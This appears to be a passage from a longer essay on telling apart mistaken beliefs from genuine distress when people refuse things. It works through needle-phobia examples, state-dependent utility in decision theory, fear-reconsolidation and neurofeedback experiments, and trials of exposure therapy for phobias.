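Amy feels calm about needles but thinks this blood test may well injure her. Ben is terrified of the needle even though he knows it won't injure him. Cara is somewhat afraid of the needle and also thinks it might injure her.

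The clinic couldn't tell them apart by offering money, because all three would turn down a payment worth 9 units and accept one worth 11. Making the test more important wouldn't help either. If the doctor suspected a serious disease and the test was worth 50, all three would take the test, and each would expect to gain 30. Ben would still suffer 20 units of distress, but his record would show only that he had followed his doctor's advice.

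### Copying, deleting and correcting

Suppose the true chance of injury is zero. A system that copies the refusals assigns the test a value of −10 for each person, while one that deletes them as errors assigns it the full +10. A third system could replace each person's *q* with zero and leave *D* unchanged.

| | Copy the refusal | Delete it as an error | Correct the belief and keep the distress |
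|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | −10 | +10 | +10 |
| Ben | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| Cara | −10 | +10 | 0 |

Copying gives the right value for Ben but undervalues the test by 20 for Amy and by 10 for Cara. Deleting gives the right value for Amy but overvalues the test by 20 for Ben and by 10 for Cara.

If a clinic acted on the copied values, it would test nobody, and nobody would gain or lose. If it acted on the deleted values and got everyone to take the test, Amy would gain 10, Ben would lose 10 and Cara would break even, for a total of zero. Correcting the beliefs would lead it to test Amy but not Ben, for a total gain of 10.

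Which of the two cruder rules is better depends on the mix of patients. Testing everyone would produce a gain of 70 among eight people like Amy and one like Ben, but a loss of 70 among eight like Ben and one like Amy. To choose between the rules, a clinic would need to know roughly what its mix was, and it can't learn that from patients' refusals.

So far, correcting a belief has left distress unchanged. But some of Cara's distress may come from thinking that the needle could injure her. If *k* is the share of a person's distress that disappears along with the false belief, the test is worth

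10 − (1 − *k*) × *D*

If correcting Cara's belief halves her distress, *k* is 0.5 and the test is worth +5 to her. If it removes all her distress, the test is worth +10, the same value a system would get by deleting her refusal. Deleting her refusal therefore amounts to assuming that knowing the facts will remove all her fear. That assumption makes no sense for Ben, who has no false belief to correct.

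If Ben also has a 1% chance of fainting and hurting himself badly enough to lose 100 units, the test is worth −11 to him instead of −10. Because fear helps cause fainting, calming him would spare him some distress and make the test safer.

### An option that neither mistake would suggest

The clinic might have a numbing cream or a different procedure that lowers Ben's distress from 20 to 5. The test would then be worth +5 to him, and he would take it. A system that copied his refusal would stop offering him tests, and one that deleted it would have no reason to spend money on the cream.

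A finger prick is one alternative when the laboratory needs only a few drops of blood. In *Needle phobia in emergency department in a rural district hospital of Nepal*, people with needle phobia gave a median anxiety rating of 2 to a finger prick and 3 to a needle in a vein. The difference is modest, and some people would find both unbearable.

Numbing cream helps only to the extent that pain is the problem. *Prevalence, causes, impacts, and management of needle phobia* describes an international survey of 1,325 adults with needle fear, of whom 37.1% ranked pain as the largest cause. If the sight of the needle entering his arm distresses Ben, numbing the skin may do little for him.

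He also has to turn up before the clinic can offer him the cream. McMurtry, Taddio and colleagues note that guidance exists for managing pain and fear during needle procedures, but that the most fearful people may refuse them altogether. A clinic that mentioned the cream in its invitation would reach more of these people than one that waited until the appointment to offer it.

### The same problem in economics

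Economists and decision theorists have known since at least the 1960s that choices may not reveal beliefs. They call each way things might turn out a state. A person's utility is state-dependent if how much she values something, such as money, depends on which state occurs.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, discusses a famous example in which Mrs Smith is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure. She wants to know what he really thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist lets him bet on the outcome.

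Mr Smith's bets would reveal his belief if money were worth the same to him whether or not she lived. But he might lose interest in money if she died. In one of Baccelli's versions, he would give up worldly concerns and prefer to have less money. His bets would then imply that he thinks her death is less likely than something impossible, even though he puts the probability at one in three.

Robert Aumann sketched this case in a letter to Leonard Savage, who had built the standard theory for inferring beliefs from choices. Tsakas (2022) recounts in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* that Savage admitted the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

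Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives a version with numbers. A man is paralysed and may or may not recover. His wife doesn't mind whether she buys an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think there is a 10% chance that he won't. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If it would be worth three times as much to her then, she must think the chance that he won't recover is 25%, and if nine times as much, 50%.

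An observer can always trade probability against utility in this way:

new utility in a state = old utility in that state × (old probability ÷ new probability)

The change cancels out in the expected utility, so every prediction stays the same. Amy, who sees a 20% chance of an injury that would lower her utility by 100, refuses the same tests as a violinist who sees a 2% chance of career-ending nerve damage that would lower hers by 1,000. Ben's distress is a further unknown, because he suffers it whether or not the needle injures him.

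The difference between the accounts matters once a system replaces a person's belief with the truth, because the result depends on what the person believed. Setting the chance of injury to zero gave different values for Amy, Ben and Cara, although their choices had not distinguished them. Some theorists have replied that the difference doesn't matter, since either account predicts the same choices. That is a fair reply if the clinic only wants to predict how many people will refuse next month.

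### Ways of separating belief from utility

Economists have proposed several solutions. The approach that Jacques Drèze began in 1961 uses cases in which people can influence what happens. Amy might pay extra for the most experienced nurse, and the amount would be some evidence of how much she minds being injured. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, rejects the common view that the problem can be solved only in such cases.

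In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), Karni and Schmeidler derived probabilities and utilities together without assuming that a person's preferences in one state resemble those in another. Karni and others have also used hypothetical choices, telling people what probabilities to assume. A doctor could ask, "If you were certain that the needle couldn't injure you, would you have the test?" Amy would say yes, Ben would say no, and Cara wouldn't mind either way.

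Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices, as this one does. Amy can say what she would do if the needle were safe, but she can't show it by her behaviour while she believes the needle is unsafe. Her answer depends on how accurately she can imagine a safe needle. Ben might say yes at home and then refuse when he sees the needle.

Tsakas's own solution is to ask people to bet on something in which they have no stake. The paralysed man's wife hears that a doctor has predicted his recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose diagnoses are random. Once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she has no reason to care whether the doctor was a charlatan, so her bets about the doctor should reflect what she believes.

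Suppose she bets as if the chance that the doctor is a charlatan is 20% if her husband recovers and 60% if he doesn't. These two figures have to average out to the 50% that the researcher gave her. If *r* is the chance of recovery that she believes in after hearing the prediction, then

0.2 × *r* + 0.6 × (1 − *r*) = 0.5

This makes *r* 25%. The chance that her husband recovers, given that the doctor is a charlatan, is then 0.2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or 10%. Since a charlatan's prediction is worthless, she also put his chance of recovery at 10% before she heard it.

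This method is ingenious, but it would be hard to use at a clinic. Amy would have to imagine that the needle had injured her and then work out the odds on a fictional expert. Ben couldn't answer, because he gives injury no chance, and Tsakas's proof assumes that people give every outcome some chance. The method also recovers only the belief, so to work out Amy's distress, the doctor would still need to know how bad the injury would be for her.

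### Assumptions that would settle it

Rawat and Rust describe a similar problem in models of people making a series of choices. The models have many more unknowns than behaviour can determine. By their count, a model with only two situations and two actions has 11 unknowns, but complete knowledge of how the person behaves provides only 2 numbers.

Researchers fill the gap with assumptions. Rawat and Rust cite a study in which researchers used professional tennis players' serves to infer what the players believe about where to serve. As in the spacecraft game, the researchers could assume the goal, because a server wants to win. They also restricted what form the beliefs could take. A clinic can't make a similar assumption about Ben, because it doesn't know how much he wants to avoid the needle.

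Economists more often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If the needle is harmless, an economist who assumes this will attribute all three refusals to a cost of 20. The test then has a net value of −10 for each person, just as if the economist had copied their refusals.

Another common method is to fix the reward for one action in advance. The example already does this by setting the reward for refusing to zero, and that doesn't distinguish Amy from Ben.

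Watching people in two environments can also help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that this can identify a person's rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. But someone who is wrong about the first environment may be wrong about the second too. If a clinic switched to a safer needle and Amy didn't know, she would still refuse the blood test.

Rawat and Rust conclude that predictions about new circumstances depend on assumptions that are hard to verify. They add that researchers have done relatively little work on whether people choose badly because they can't work out the best option or because their beliefs are irrational. Ben's case fits neither description, because his beliefs are true and he is right that the test would leave him worse off.

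### Observations that would tell the three apart

The table shows what should happen if a clinic tries four interventions, assuming that the relief in the last row cuts distress by three quarters and changes nothing else.

| What the clinic does | Amy | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convinces the person that injury is impossible | Accepts (+10) | Refuses (−10) | Could go either way (0) |
| Offers bets on injury | Bets as if the chance is 20% | Bets as if it is 0% | Bets as if it is 10% |
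| Asks how bad the test would feel | Not bad | Terrible | Fairly bad |
| Relieves distress without giving information | Refuses (−10) | Accepts (+5) | Refuses (−2.5) |

Information and relief have opposite effects on Amy and Ben. Cara needs both, which would make the test worth +7.5 to her. If a clinic tried only the cream, she would still refuse, and the clinic might wrongly conclude that distress did not contribute to her refusal.

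A patient who still refuses the blood test after reading a leaflet may be terrified, like Ben, or may not believe the leaflet, like the people of Happyville. The clinic should therefore ask her how likely she now thinks injury is.

Observers can also misread why people change their minds. McLenon and Rogers describe a study of Japanese children with needle fear in which 52.2% were unwilling to have a vaccine before taking part in an educational event and 27.5% were unwilling afterwards. The children may have learned that needles are safe, but they may also have got used to the subject or wanted to please the adults. Information can correct a belief only if the belief is false. A doctor can't honestly tell a patient who fainted at her last three blood tests that nothing will happen at the fourth.

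The Amsterdam experiments suggest that a bet can separate what frightened people expect from the numbers they first give. A bet on one's own injury is harder to interpret than a bet on a spider, because an injured person may need the money more. If money would be worth twice as much to Cara after an injury, she would bet as if the chance of injury were 18% when she believed it was 10%, because the bet would in effect be insurance.

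Another problem with a bet on fainting is that the patient can affect the result, for example by skipping breakfast. A bet on how often other patients faint avoids both problems, but she may think she is more likely to faint than they are.

The most direct way to find out how bad the test would feel to Ben is to ask him, but people's answers may not separate distress from expected harm. In the international survey of adults with needle fear, 95.5% said that pain contributed to their fear, 95.2% said that something going wrong did, and 94.2% said that fainting or dizziness did. Perhaps nearly everyone resembles Cara. Or perhaps people who dislike needles agree with every reason listed, in which case we can learn little from their answers about how much each reason matters.

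The survey's participants rated their fear at 5.7 out of 10 on average. A doctor can't subtract this rating from the value of a blood test, because the two aren't in the same units. She could ask Ben what he would put up with to avoid the needle, such as an hour in a waiting room or a week of headaches. But Amy might accept the same headaches to avoid an injury, so the doctor would have to ask Ben to assume that the test is safe.

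Nurses' observations can't replace asking patients how they feel. The nurses in Taiwan noted hesitation, agitation, pallor, sweating and near-fainting, and Yuan and colleagues counted any marked sign as distress. Patients who were also having a colonoscopy had about 3.5 times the odds of a recorded reaction. They may have been more nervous, but the fasting and laxatives that usually precede a colonoscopy could also make a calm person turn pale.

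If Ben accepts the test once he has numbing cream, he probably refused it because of his distress. But the offer of cream could also change what a patient believes about the test. Amy might accept because she decides that such a careful clinic is unlikely to injure her. Another patient might take the cream as a warning that the test will hurt. The nurse could reduce this problem by explaining that the cream numbs the skin but doesn't change the risk of injury.

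Changing the procedure is a less clean test than using the cream. A finger prick is less frightening than a needle in a vein, but Amy may also think it is less dangerous, so she and Ben might both accept it. *Self-arranged exposure for overcoming blood-injection-injury Phobia* describes how therapists teach people with blood phobia to tense their muscles, which helps prevent fainting. Someone who agrees to a test after learning the technique may be less distressed, or may correctly expect to stay conscious.

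A busy clinic might reasonably skip all this and offer everyone the facts and the cream together. If both worked as in the example, the test would be worth +10 to Amy, +5 to Ben and +7.5 to Cara, and all three would have it. The clinic still wouldn't know who had needed the facts and who had needed the cream. If it later sent out only the leaflet to save money, Ben would refuse again.

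## Experiments in which avoidance, bodily response and felt fear separate

To tell who needed the numbing cream, the clinic had to know how bad the needle felt to each patient. A system could look for evidence of this in what frightened people do, how their bodies react and what they say. According to *The ecology of human fear* (2015), clinical researchers divide fear in much the same way, into subjective apprehension, bodily arousal and attempts to avoid the threat. Psychologists have found ways to change one of these while another stays the same or changes only months later, so Ruth's phone can't rely on whichever is easiest to measure.

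### A pill after two minutes with a tarantula

Some of these experiments test the theory that a frightening memory may become unstable for a few hours after someone recalls it, so the brain has to store it again, a process called reconsolidation. A drug that interrupts this process might weaken the fear attached to the memory. Merel Kindt's group in Amsterdam, where Elsey also worked, has tried this with propranolol, a common beta-blocker.

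The group first studied fears it had created in the laboratory by giving volunteers electric shocks after a harmless cue. Kindt (2018), in *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory*, reports that a single pill, taken around the time the volunteers encountered the cue again, stopped the cue from strengthening their startle response. They still expected the shock, whereas Owen is terrified without expecting a crash.

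Soeter and Kindt (2015), in *An abrupt transformation of phobic behavior after a post-retrieval amnesic agent*, then tried the method on 45 people who were already afraid of spiders. Fifteen spent two minutes near a tarantula and then took 40 mg of propranolol. Another 15 had the same exposure but took a placebo, and the last 15 took propranolol without the exposure. To make the exposure frightening enough, the experimenters told people they would have to touch the tarantula, but closed the terrarium before anyone did.

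Four days later, everyone who had both encountered the tarantula and taken the drug touched one. The other two groups didn't improve. The treated group's improvement lasted at least a year. But their scores on spider-fear questionnaires had not fallen 11 days after treatment. They had fallen by the next measurement, at three months.

The treated participants' fear in the presence of a spider had apparently dropped along with their avoidance. Filmer, Peters and colleagues (2022) mention in *Over the Edge* that the participants also reported less distress during the approach test. Only their answers to general questions about spiders lagged behind, so they probably did not spend weeks able to touch tarantulas while feeling as frightened as ever. Someone who has run away from spiders for 20 years may still describe herself as terrified of them after one successful afternoon.

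If Ruth answered a monthly question on her phone about whether she was afraid of dogs, her answers could therefore continue to show fear that she no longer felt. It would be better to ask how she felt just after she had passed a dog.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The 2015 experiment didn't require participants to have a diagnosable phobia. Elsey and Kindt (2021), in *Placebo and Non-specific Effects in Reconsolidation-Based Treatment for Arachnophobia*, tested a similar procedure on 26 people who had one, giving half of them propranolol and half a placebo. About a week later, 46% of the propranolol group and 62% of the placebo group touched a tarantula. With 13 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from the drug, but the results were nothing like the all-or-nothing effect of 2015.

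The patients also rated their distress from 0 to 100 while standing in front of the open terrarium. On average, the propranolol group's ratings fell from about 91 at the treatment session to 71 at the later test, and the placebo group's from 87 to 60. Filmer's group used a version of the same scale on which 50 means moderate distress and 75 means severe. So just over half of these patients touched the tarantula, in a sample whose average distress a moment earlier was well above moderate. (The average includes the patients who refused, and they may have been the most distressed.)

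In earlier pilot work, Elsey and Kindt tested patients before treatment to see how near they could get to a spider, and excluded those who got too near. Many patients pushed themselves to reach the top score "under considerable duress" because they thought it would help them overcome their fear, so the test excluded people who really were frightened.

To find out when propranolol stops working, Filmer and colleagues gave it to 43 people with a fear of spiders, after either about three minutes with a tarantula or about 14. They expected the longer encounter to stop the drug from working, but both groups improved by similar amounts. Since nobody received a placebo, the improvement might have had nothing to do with propranolol. The researchers stopped recruiting early, under a rule they had set in advance, because fewer than half of the three-minute group touched the tarantula afterwards.

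In the largest of these spider experiments, *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial*, Peters, Filmer and colleagues (2025) treated 69 people with a diagnosed spider phobia. All of them had a short, demanding encounter with a tarantula and then took a pill. One group took propranolol and met spiders again two days later. A second group did the same with a placebo. The third took propranolol but didn't meet spiders in the laboratory again for four weeks.

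Two days after treatment, the propranolol group went slightly nearer to the tarantula than the placebo group, but the data were only 1.5 times as likely if the drug helped as if it didn't. Over the following year, people who had taken propranolol and met spiders within days approached the tarantula more than the placebo group did, and the data were about 35 times as likely if the groups differed as if they didn't. People who had taken propranolol but waited four weeks did no better than the placebo group.

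Before anyone had met a spider again, the three groups reported similar levels of fear. Reported fear dropped sharply after the meeting at two days, including in the placebo group. Peters and colleagues suggest that people changed their view of themselves once they found they could approach a spider without panicking. This would also explain the lag in the 2015 study. But the drug's later advantage in reported fear appeared only among the participants who answered the questionnaire after a year, not in the full sample.

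It is unclear whether propranolol does much for a phobia. The review *Modulation of naturalistic maladaptive memories using behavioural and pharmacological reconsolidation-interfering strategies* found a medium average benefit for drugs in studies of phobia and trauma, but the 2015 experiment contributed disproportionately to that average. Kindt has founded a clinic that offers this kind of treatment, although her group has published disappointing results of its own.

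The doubts about the drug matter less for measuring distress, because patients on placebo also showed that people can touch a tarantula while very distressed, and that their general opinion of their fear may change only after they have tested it.

### Calming the body without telling the person

Another group of researchers tried to weaken the body's reaction to a feared thing without showing it to the person. Their method, decoded neurofeedback, uses a brain scanner and a program that detects the pattern of brain activity a particular picture produces. The person gets a reward whenever the pattern appears with no picture on the screen.

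*Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* (2019) describes an early experiment in which Koizumi and colleagues used shocks to make volunteers afraid of two pictures. They then told the volunteers to "somehow" regulate their brain activity to earn a reward. The volunteers didn't know that the reward depended on producing the brain pattern for one of the pictures, but they learned to produce it by trial and error. Afterwards, their bodies reacted less to that picture.

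This would be awkward to use on a phobia, because the program normally has to learn the person's pattern of brain activity for the feared animal first, which means showing them the animal repeatedly. In 2018, Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues avoided this by using the brain activity of other people who had seen snakes, for example, to work out what one person's pattern for a snake should look like, as *Towards a common template for neural reinforcement of finger individuation* explains.

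After the training, participants sweated less at pictures of the target animal, as measured by skin conductance. The amygdala, a brain region that helps detect and respond to threats, also reacted less. But participants' ratings of their fear didn't reliably change. In 2024, Cushing and colleagues reported a small double-blind trial in people with animal phobias, in which the amygdala's response fell for the targeted animal but not for a comparison animal. That result doesn't show whether the patients suffered less, because an amygdala response doesn't measure how someone feels.

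If the ratings in 2018 were accurate, the training reduced people's bodily responses but left their fear as bad as before. The ratings have an advantage over most reports after treatment because the participants didn't know which animal the researchers had targeted, so they had no reason to report less fear of it to please anybody.

However, the ratings may have lagged, as the spider questionnaires did. A woman who has always feared snakes may give a picture of one a high fear rating because she knows this about herself, without checking how she feels. The samples were also small, so the experiments could have missed a small change in felt fear. *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments* adds that few research groups have run such experiments and that nobody is sure how the method works.

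Researchers have also produced bodily reactions to feared things that people did not consciously see. According to *Systematic Review of Studies on Subliminal Exposure to Phobic Stimuli*, Öhman and Soares showed people with phobias pictures of what they feared, each covered almost immediately by another picture. Their bodies reacted, which Öhman and Soares called "unconscious anxiety". Some researchers doubt that people see nothing at all in such experiments. If they do see nothing, a sensor could detect a reaction to a picture of a spider in someone who would truthfully say that nothing was bothering her.

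Physician's Weekly describes an experiment in which people with a spider phobia saw pictures of spiders for 30 milliseconds each, too briefly to identify them. A few minutes later, they avoided a live tarantula less than before.

### One fear system or two

To explain results like these, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine proposed in 2016 that one set of brain circuits, including the amygdala, detects threats and produces defensive behaviour and bodily changes, while other circuits, mainly in the cortex, produce the conscious feeling of fear. The two sets usually operate together, since a person who notices her heart pounding beside a snake has good reason to feel afraid. But they can respond differently, and a treatment that works on one may do little for the other.

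LeDoux once called the amygdala's circuit a "fear system" but, according to *Understanding Emotions*, came to think this was a mistake because people use the word *fear* for a conscious feeling. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) argues that humans inherited a "defensive survival circuit" from their animal ancestors, and that its basic function of detecting and responding to danger may go back to the beginning of life. A function that simple could operate without any feeling.

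Researchers often test anxiety drugs on rats by measuring whether the rats freeze less or explore more. If LeDoux and Pine are right, a drug that has these effects might make a patient less inclined to avoid things but leave her feeling just as anxious.

Other neuroscientists think that a single system produces the behaviour, the bodily changes and the feeling. *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”* (2022) attributes such a view to Jaak Panksepp, who thought that rats and humans share an inherited system that produces both the experience of fear and its outward signs. In a 2018 reply to LeDoux and Pine, Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington defended a single system and warned that a return to subjective reports would make psychiatry depend on unreliable evidence and waste what scientists had learned from animals.

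A defender of the single system can accept that the signs of fear can separate, because each sign also has other causes. A patient who is determined to get better can hold her hand still beside a tarantula, and her pulse can settle because she has been sitting down. A separation between two signs therefore doesn't prove that different systems produced them.

Brain scans haven't settled whether felt fear and bodily reactions come from one system or two. Taschereau-Dumouchel, Kawato and Lau (2019), in *Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates*, found that felt fear and bodily reactions go with different brain activity, as LeDoux and Pine would expect. But a single system would also need to send signals to different parts of the brain to make a person sweat and to let her say she is afraid. Björkstrand, Agren and colleagues (2020),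 in *Decrease in amygdala activity during repeated exposure to spider images predicts avoidance*, linked changes in amygdala activity to how much people with spider fear avoided spiders. Both sides can explain this result, since both connect the amygdala with defensive behaviour.

The dispute affects how far a system should trust a sensor over a person's own report. Suppose Ruth says she felt fine as she passed the terrier, but her skin conductance rose sharply. On the single-system view, the reading is a reason to suspect that she was more frightened than she admits. On the two-system view, her body may have reacted to the dog while she felt fine, in which case there was no unpleasant feeling to count. Neither view would justify ignoring her if she said she was terrified and the sensor showed nothing.

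### Choosing a measure of distress

Each kind of evidence can mislead in both directions.

| Evidence | Can miss distress if | Can suggest too much distress if |
|---|---|---|
| A rating during the encounter | She hides her fear | She exaggerates, or reports what she expected to feel |
| A questionnaire about the fear in general | She decides after one good day that she is cured | She hasn't yet noticed that she has improved |
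| Approach or avoidance | She forces herself to approach | She avoids out of habit, or for some other reason |
| Pulse, sweating or brain activity | Training has calmed her body but not her fear | She is excited, dizzy or out of breath |

Physiological measures are hard to interpret, although people can't easily fake them. In the trial by Peters and colleagues, heart rate and blood pressure had fallen substantially in all three groups by 90 minutes after the pill, and they didn't fall measurably more on propranolol. The researchers suspect that patients arrived anxious about the session and then had a long rest, which could have hidden any effect of the drug. Blood phobia also shows that fear doesn't always raise the pulse.

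People's expectations can also affect their behaviour. Peters's group cites an experiment by Siegel and Peterson in which people with a fear of spiders who took a placebo, believing it was propranolol, approached a tarantula more than those who knew it was a placebo. If Ruth read a message on her phone saying that it had found a cure, she might walk closer to the terrier for a day or two whether or not she felt any better.

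A questionnaire's format can also hide changes. The Spider Phobia Questionnaire, used in several of these experiments, has 31 true-or-false items. Elsey and Kindt worried that someone whose fear had eased a little, and who was looking for signs of progress, would change the same answers as someone whose fear had almost gone. They later sent their patients a version with six possible answers to each item. It showed no hidden advantage for propranolol, so the true-or-false format probably hadn't distorted that result. But if Ruth answered only yes-or-no questions on her phone, her answers still wouldn't show gradual changes.

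The best single measure of how bad fear feels is a rating the person gives during it or just after, because this comes closest to the feeling itself. The other measures depend on such ratings. Researchers can treat a burst of sweating as a sign of distress only because people who sweat like that have often said they were distressed. Without those reports, researchers couldn't distinguish Owen on his plane from the woman who enjoys roller-coasters.

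One rating isn't enough, though, because fear also has a duration. A rough estimate multiplies each rating by how long the feeling lasts:

hedonic cost ≈ sum over periods of (distress rating × minutes)

Suppose Ruth rates the minute beside the terrier at 80, and the two hours of dread on Sunday evening at 20. Multiplying each rating by its length in minutes gives 80 for the encounter and 2,400 for the dread. A phone survey that covered only the times when a dog was near would record about 3% of the total. This calculation assumes that a rating of 80 is four times as bad as a rating of 20, which nobody has shown. If Ruth would much rather have the two hours of dread than the single minute, the formula needs to give more weight to high ratings.

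Comparing ratings between people is harder still, because one person's 50 may feel like another's 70. Labelling the numbers with words helps a little, but people may also differ in what they call severe. This is a serious problem for the Director of Happyville, who has to add up the fear of a whole town, but less of one for Ruth's phone, which only has to compare her own walks.

Someone who always avoids what she fears has no encounters to rate. Filmer and colleagues asked people who refused a step of the approach test how distressed they thought they would have been doing it. Ruth's phone could prompt her to answer the same question about the walks she doesn't take. Her answers should probably be adjusted down somewhat, since such predictions are often too high, but the size of the adjustment can't be estimated until she has walked past a few dogs and rated her fear.

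Behaviour and bodily signs are still useful for deciding when to ask about fear. If Ruth stops crossing the road to avoid the terrier, the phone shouldn't treat her fear as gone. It should ask her to rate it. If she still rates her fear at 80 when she passes the dog, her new route is worse for her than the old one. If she answers 10 while her pulse is racing, the phone should give most weight to her answer, since she may have been hurrying to work, and ask again another day.

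## Exposure and accommodation as ways to reduce distress

Suppose Ruth's phone has collected enough ratings to measure how bad her fear of dogs is. It could then plan routes that keep her away from them. This takes her distress seriously, but if avoiding dogs helps to keep her afraid of them, each detour spares her some fear now and makes later fear more likely.

Psychologists explain this partly by the relief she feels within seconds of crossing the road, which rewards her for crossing and makes her more likely to do it again. She also leaves before she can find out how the encounter would have gone. Exposure, a treatment that uses planned contact with what a person fears, lets her find out.

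### Two explanations of exposure

The older explanation is habituation, the weakening of a reaction when its cause continues for long enough, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. *One session treatment (OST) is equivalent to multi‐session cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT)* (Wright, Tindall and colleagues, 2022) describes a treatment that follows this principle. A child and a therapist list frightening situations from easiest to hardest, and the child stays in each one until the anxiety has fallen by at least half.

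According to the newer explanation, inhibitory learning, Ruth's old association between dogs and danger never disappears. She forms a second memory, of being near a dog when nothing terrible happened, and this competes with the first. She can learn this even if she is still frightened when the session ends, as long as the encounter differs from what she expected. Her fear could come back if a long break, an unfamiliar dog or something else revived the old memory.

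Freeman, Haselton and colleagues (2018), in *Automated psychological therapy using immersive virtual reality*, built a treatment for fear of heights around memories of safety. A virtual coach asked people to test their predictions rather than wait for their anxiety to fall. It also asked them to do without defences such as holding on to something or closing their eyes, because someone who clings to a railing may conclude that only the railing kept her safe.

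The Amsterdam betting experiments raise a difficulty for this approach. If Ruth already expects not to be bitten, she learns little from not being bitten. But most participants in *Expectations of objective threats and aversive feelings in specific fears* were more worried about how they would feel than about the danger. Perhaps Ruth needs to learn that the fear is bearable and doesn't keep rising. She could still learn that by standing beside the terrier for twenty minutes.

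### Three hours with a therapist

Many more trials have tested exposure than propranolol or neurofeedback. In the 1980s, the Swedish psychologist Lars-Göran Öst developed a single-session version. *One-session treatment of specific phobias* (2008) describes a session of at most three hours in which a therapist guides the person through increasingly frightening steps, demonstrates them, questions the person's beliefs and praises progress. *D‐cycloserine‐augmented one‐session treatment of specific phobias in children and adolescents* describes a version for children, in which a child might meet a small dog, then a medium one, then a large one. Every child in that study completed the session.

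*Single-Session Therapy by Appointment for the Treatment of Anxiety Disorders* reviews six trials in adults, several by Öst, that compared one three-hour session with four or five sessions totaling five to eight hours. People improved in both formats. Each trial had only 28 to 55 participants, but five of the trials followed people for a year.

A much larger comparison of single-session and multi-session treatment combined 67 studies of 1,758 adults and children. Bronwyn Graham and Sophie Li, two of the researchers, summarised it in an article that UNSW (2022) republished. Both formats greatly reduced fear and avoidance, but the single session took an average of 2 hours 40 minutes, compared with 5 hours for several sessions. The researchers compared fear and avoidance before and after treatment, so their figures include any improvement that would have happened without treatment.

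Wright and colleagues' ASPECT trial tested the single session in ordinary English mental health services. They randomly assigned 268 children aged 7 to 16 to one-session treatment or to the usual course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which also includes exposure. Most had severe phobias, and the most common fears were of vomiting, dogs and injections. Before treatment, the typical child managed three of ten steps towards the feared thing. Six months later, the average was 7.4 steps after the single session and 7.1 after CBT. The result was well within the limit the researchers had set in advance for judging the single session no worse in practice.

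However, 73% of the children followed up in each group still had a phobia. About three in ten had attended no treatment, in some cases because of the COVID-19 pandemic, but about two thirds of the children who had the treatment as planned also still had a phobia. Evidently, many children could go much closer to what they feared without losing the phobia. Because of the pandemic, only 149 children took the approach test at six months. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from treatment.

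### An automated coach on the tenth floor

Freeman's group did compare treatment with no treatment. They recruited 100 adults in Oxfordshire who had feared heights for an average of 30 years. For two weeks, 49 had sessions in a virtual-reality headset and 51 carried on as usual. The sessions took place in the atrium of a virtual ten-storey office building, where the coach set tasks such as rescuing a cat from a tree and playing a xylophone near an edge. Each person chose which of the lower floors to start on and when to move up.

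After an average of about two hours in virtual reality, the treated group's scores on a fear questionnaire (range 16 to 80) fell from 52.5 to 28.1. The comparison group's scores fell from 54.2 to 53.0. The difference was about two standard deviations, which is very large. Two weeks later, 34 of the 49 treated people scored below the level of fear needed to enter the trial, compared with none of the 51 people in the comparison group.

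That questionnaire asked people to imagine being on a ladder and a high balcony, and included fears of falling or getting hurt, so an improvement could partly reflect a change in what they said about the danger. But the treated group's ratings of anxiety in 20 situations also fell, from 59 to 24 out of 120, while the comparison group's rose slightly. The researchers never took anyone to a real height, and they stopped following people after four weeks. Oxford VR, the company that owns the treatment, helped to fund and design the trial, and some of the researchers worked for it.

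Other trials of virtual reality suggest a smaller benefit. The 2026 meta-analysis *Innovative virtual reality exposure therapy for anxiety and posttraumatic stress disorder* combined 11 studies of phobia and found an average benefit of 0.98 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.60 to 1.37. That is still large, but about half what Freeman and colleagues found. Results varied a lot, and the analysis attributed about 79% of the variation to differences between studies rather than chance.

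Exposure also does better than a placebo. *Psychological approaches in the treatment of specific phobias* (2008), which combined 33 randomised trials, found that it outperformed both placebo treatments and other kinds of psychotherapy. Contact with the real thing worked better than imagined or virtual contact immediately after treatment, but not at follow-up. (The patients on placebo in the propranolol experiments had spent time near a tarantula too, so some of their improvement may have been due to exposure.)

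Treatment can have a large average benefit and still leave many people with a phobia. Cuijpers (2024), in *Absolute and relative outcomes of psychotherapies*, reports that only 32% of people with a specific phobia respond to psychotherapy. *Response and Remission Rates in Internet-Based Cognitive Behavior Therapy* gives a response rate of 92.3% for internet treatment of spider phobia, but it counts any improvement in score too large to be explained by measurement error. The rate of remission, a stricter standard, was 69%. Anyone who quotes Ruth a success rate should also tell her how it defines success.

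### People who refuse, stop or relapse

Trials of exposure include only people who were willing to try it. For a trial with spiders, *The efficacy of augmented reality exposure therapy* reports that researchers invited 176 suitable people, but 67% didn't follow through and only 55 completed the study. The 67% isn't the rate at which people refuse to face a spider, because people had various reasons and some would only have gone on a waiting list. But if a third of the people offered exposure went ahead, and 32% of those responded to treatment, offering it to 100 people would help about 11.

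Fewer people leave once they have started. In trials of CBT for adults, about 8% of people with specific phobias drop out. In Freeman's trial, two of the 49 people assigned to the headset stopped because they found the sessions too difficult. People may drop out more often when they are treated without a therapist. *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* found that dropout was often higher in digital treatment than in the comparison groups, but it doesn't report dropout for phobias separately.

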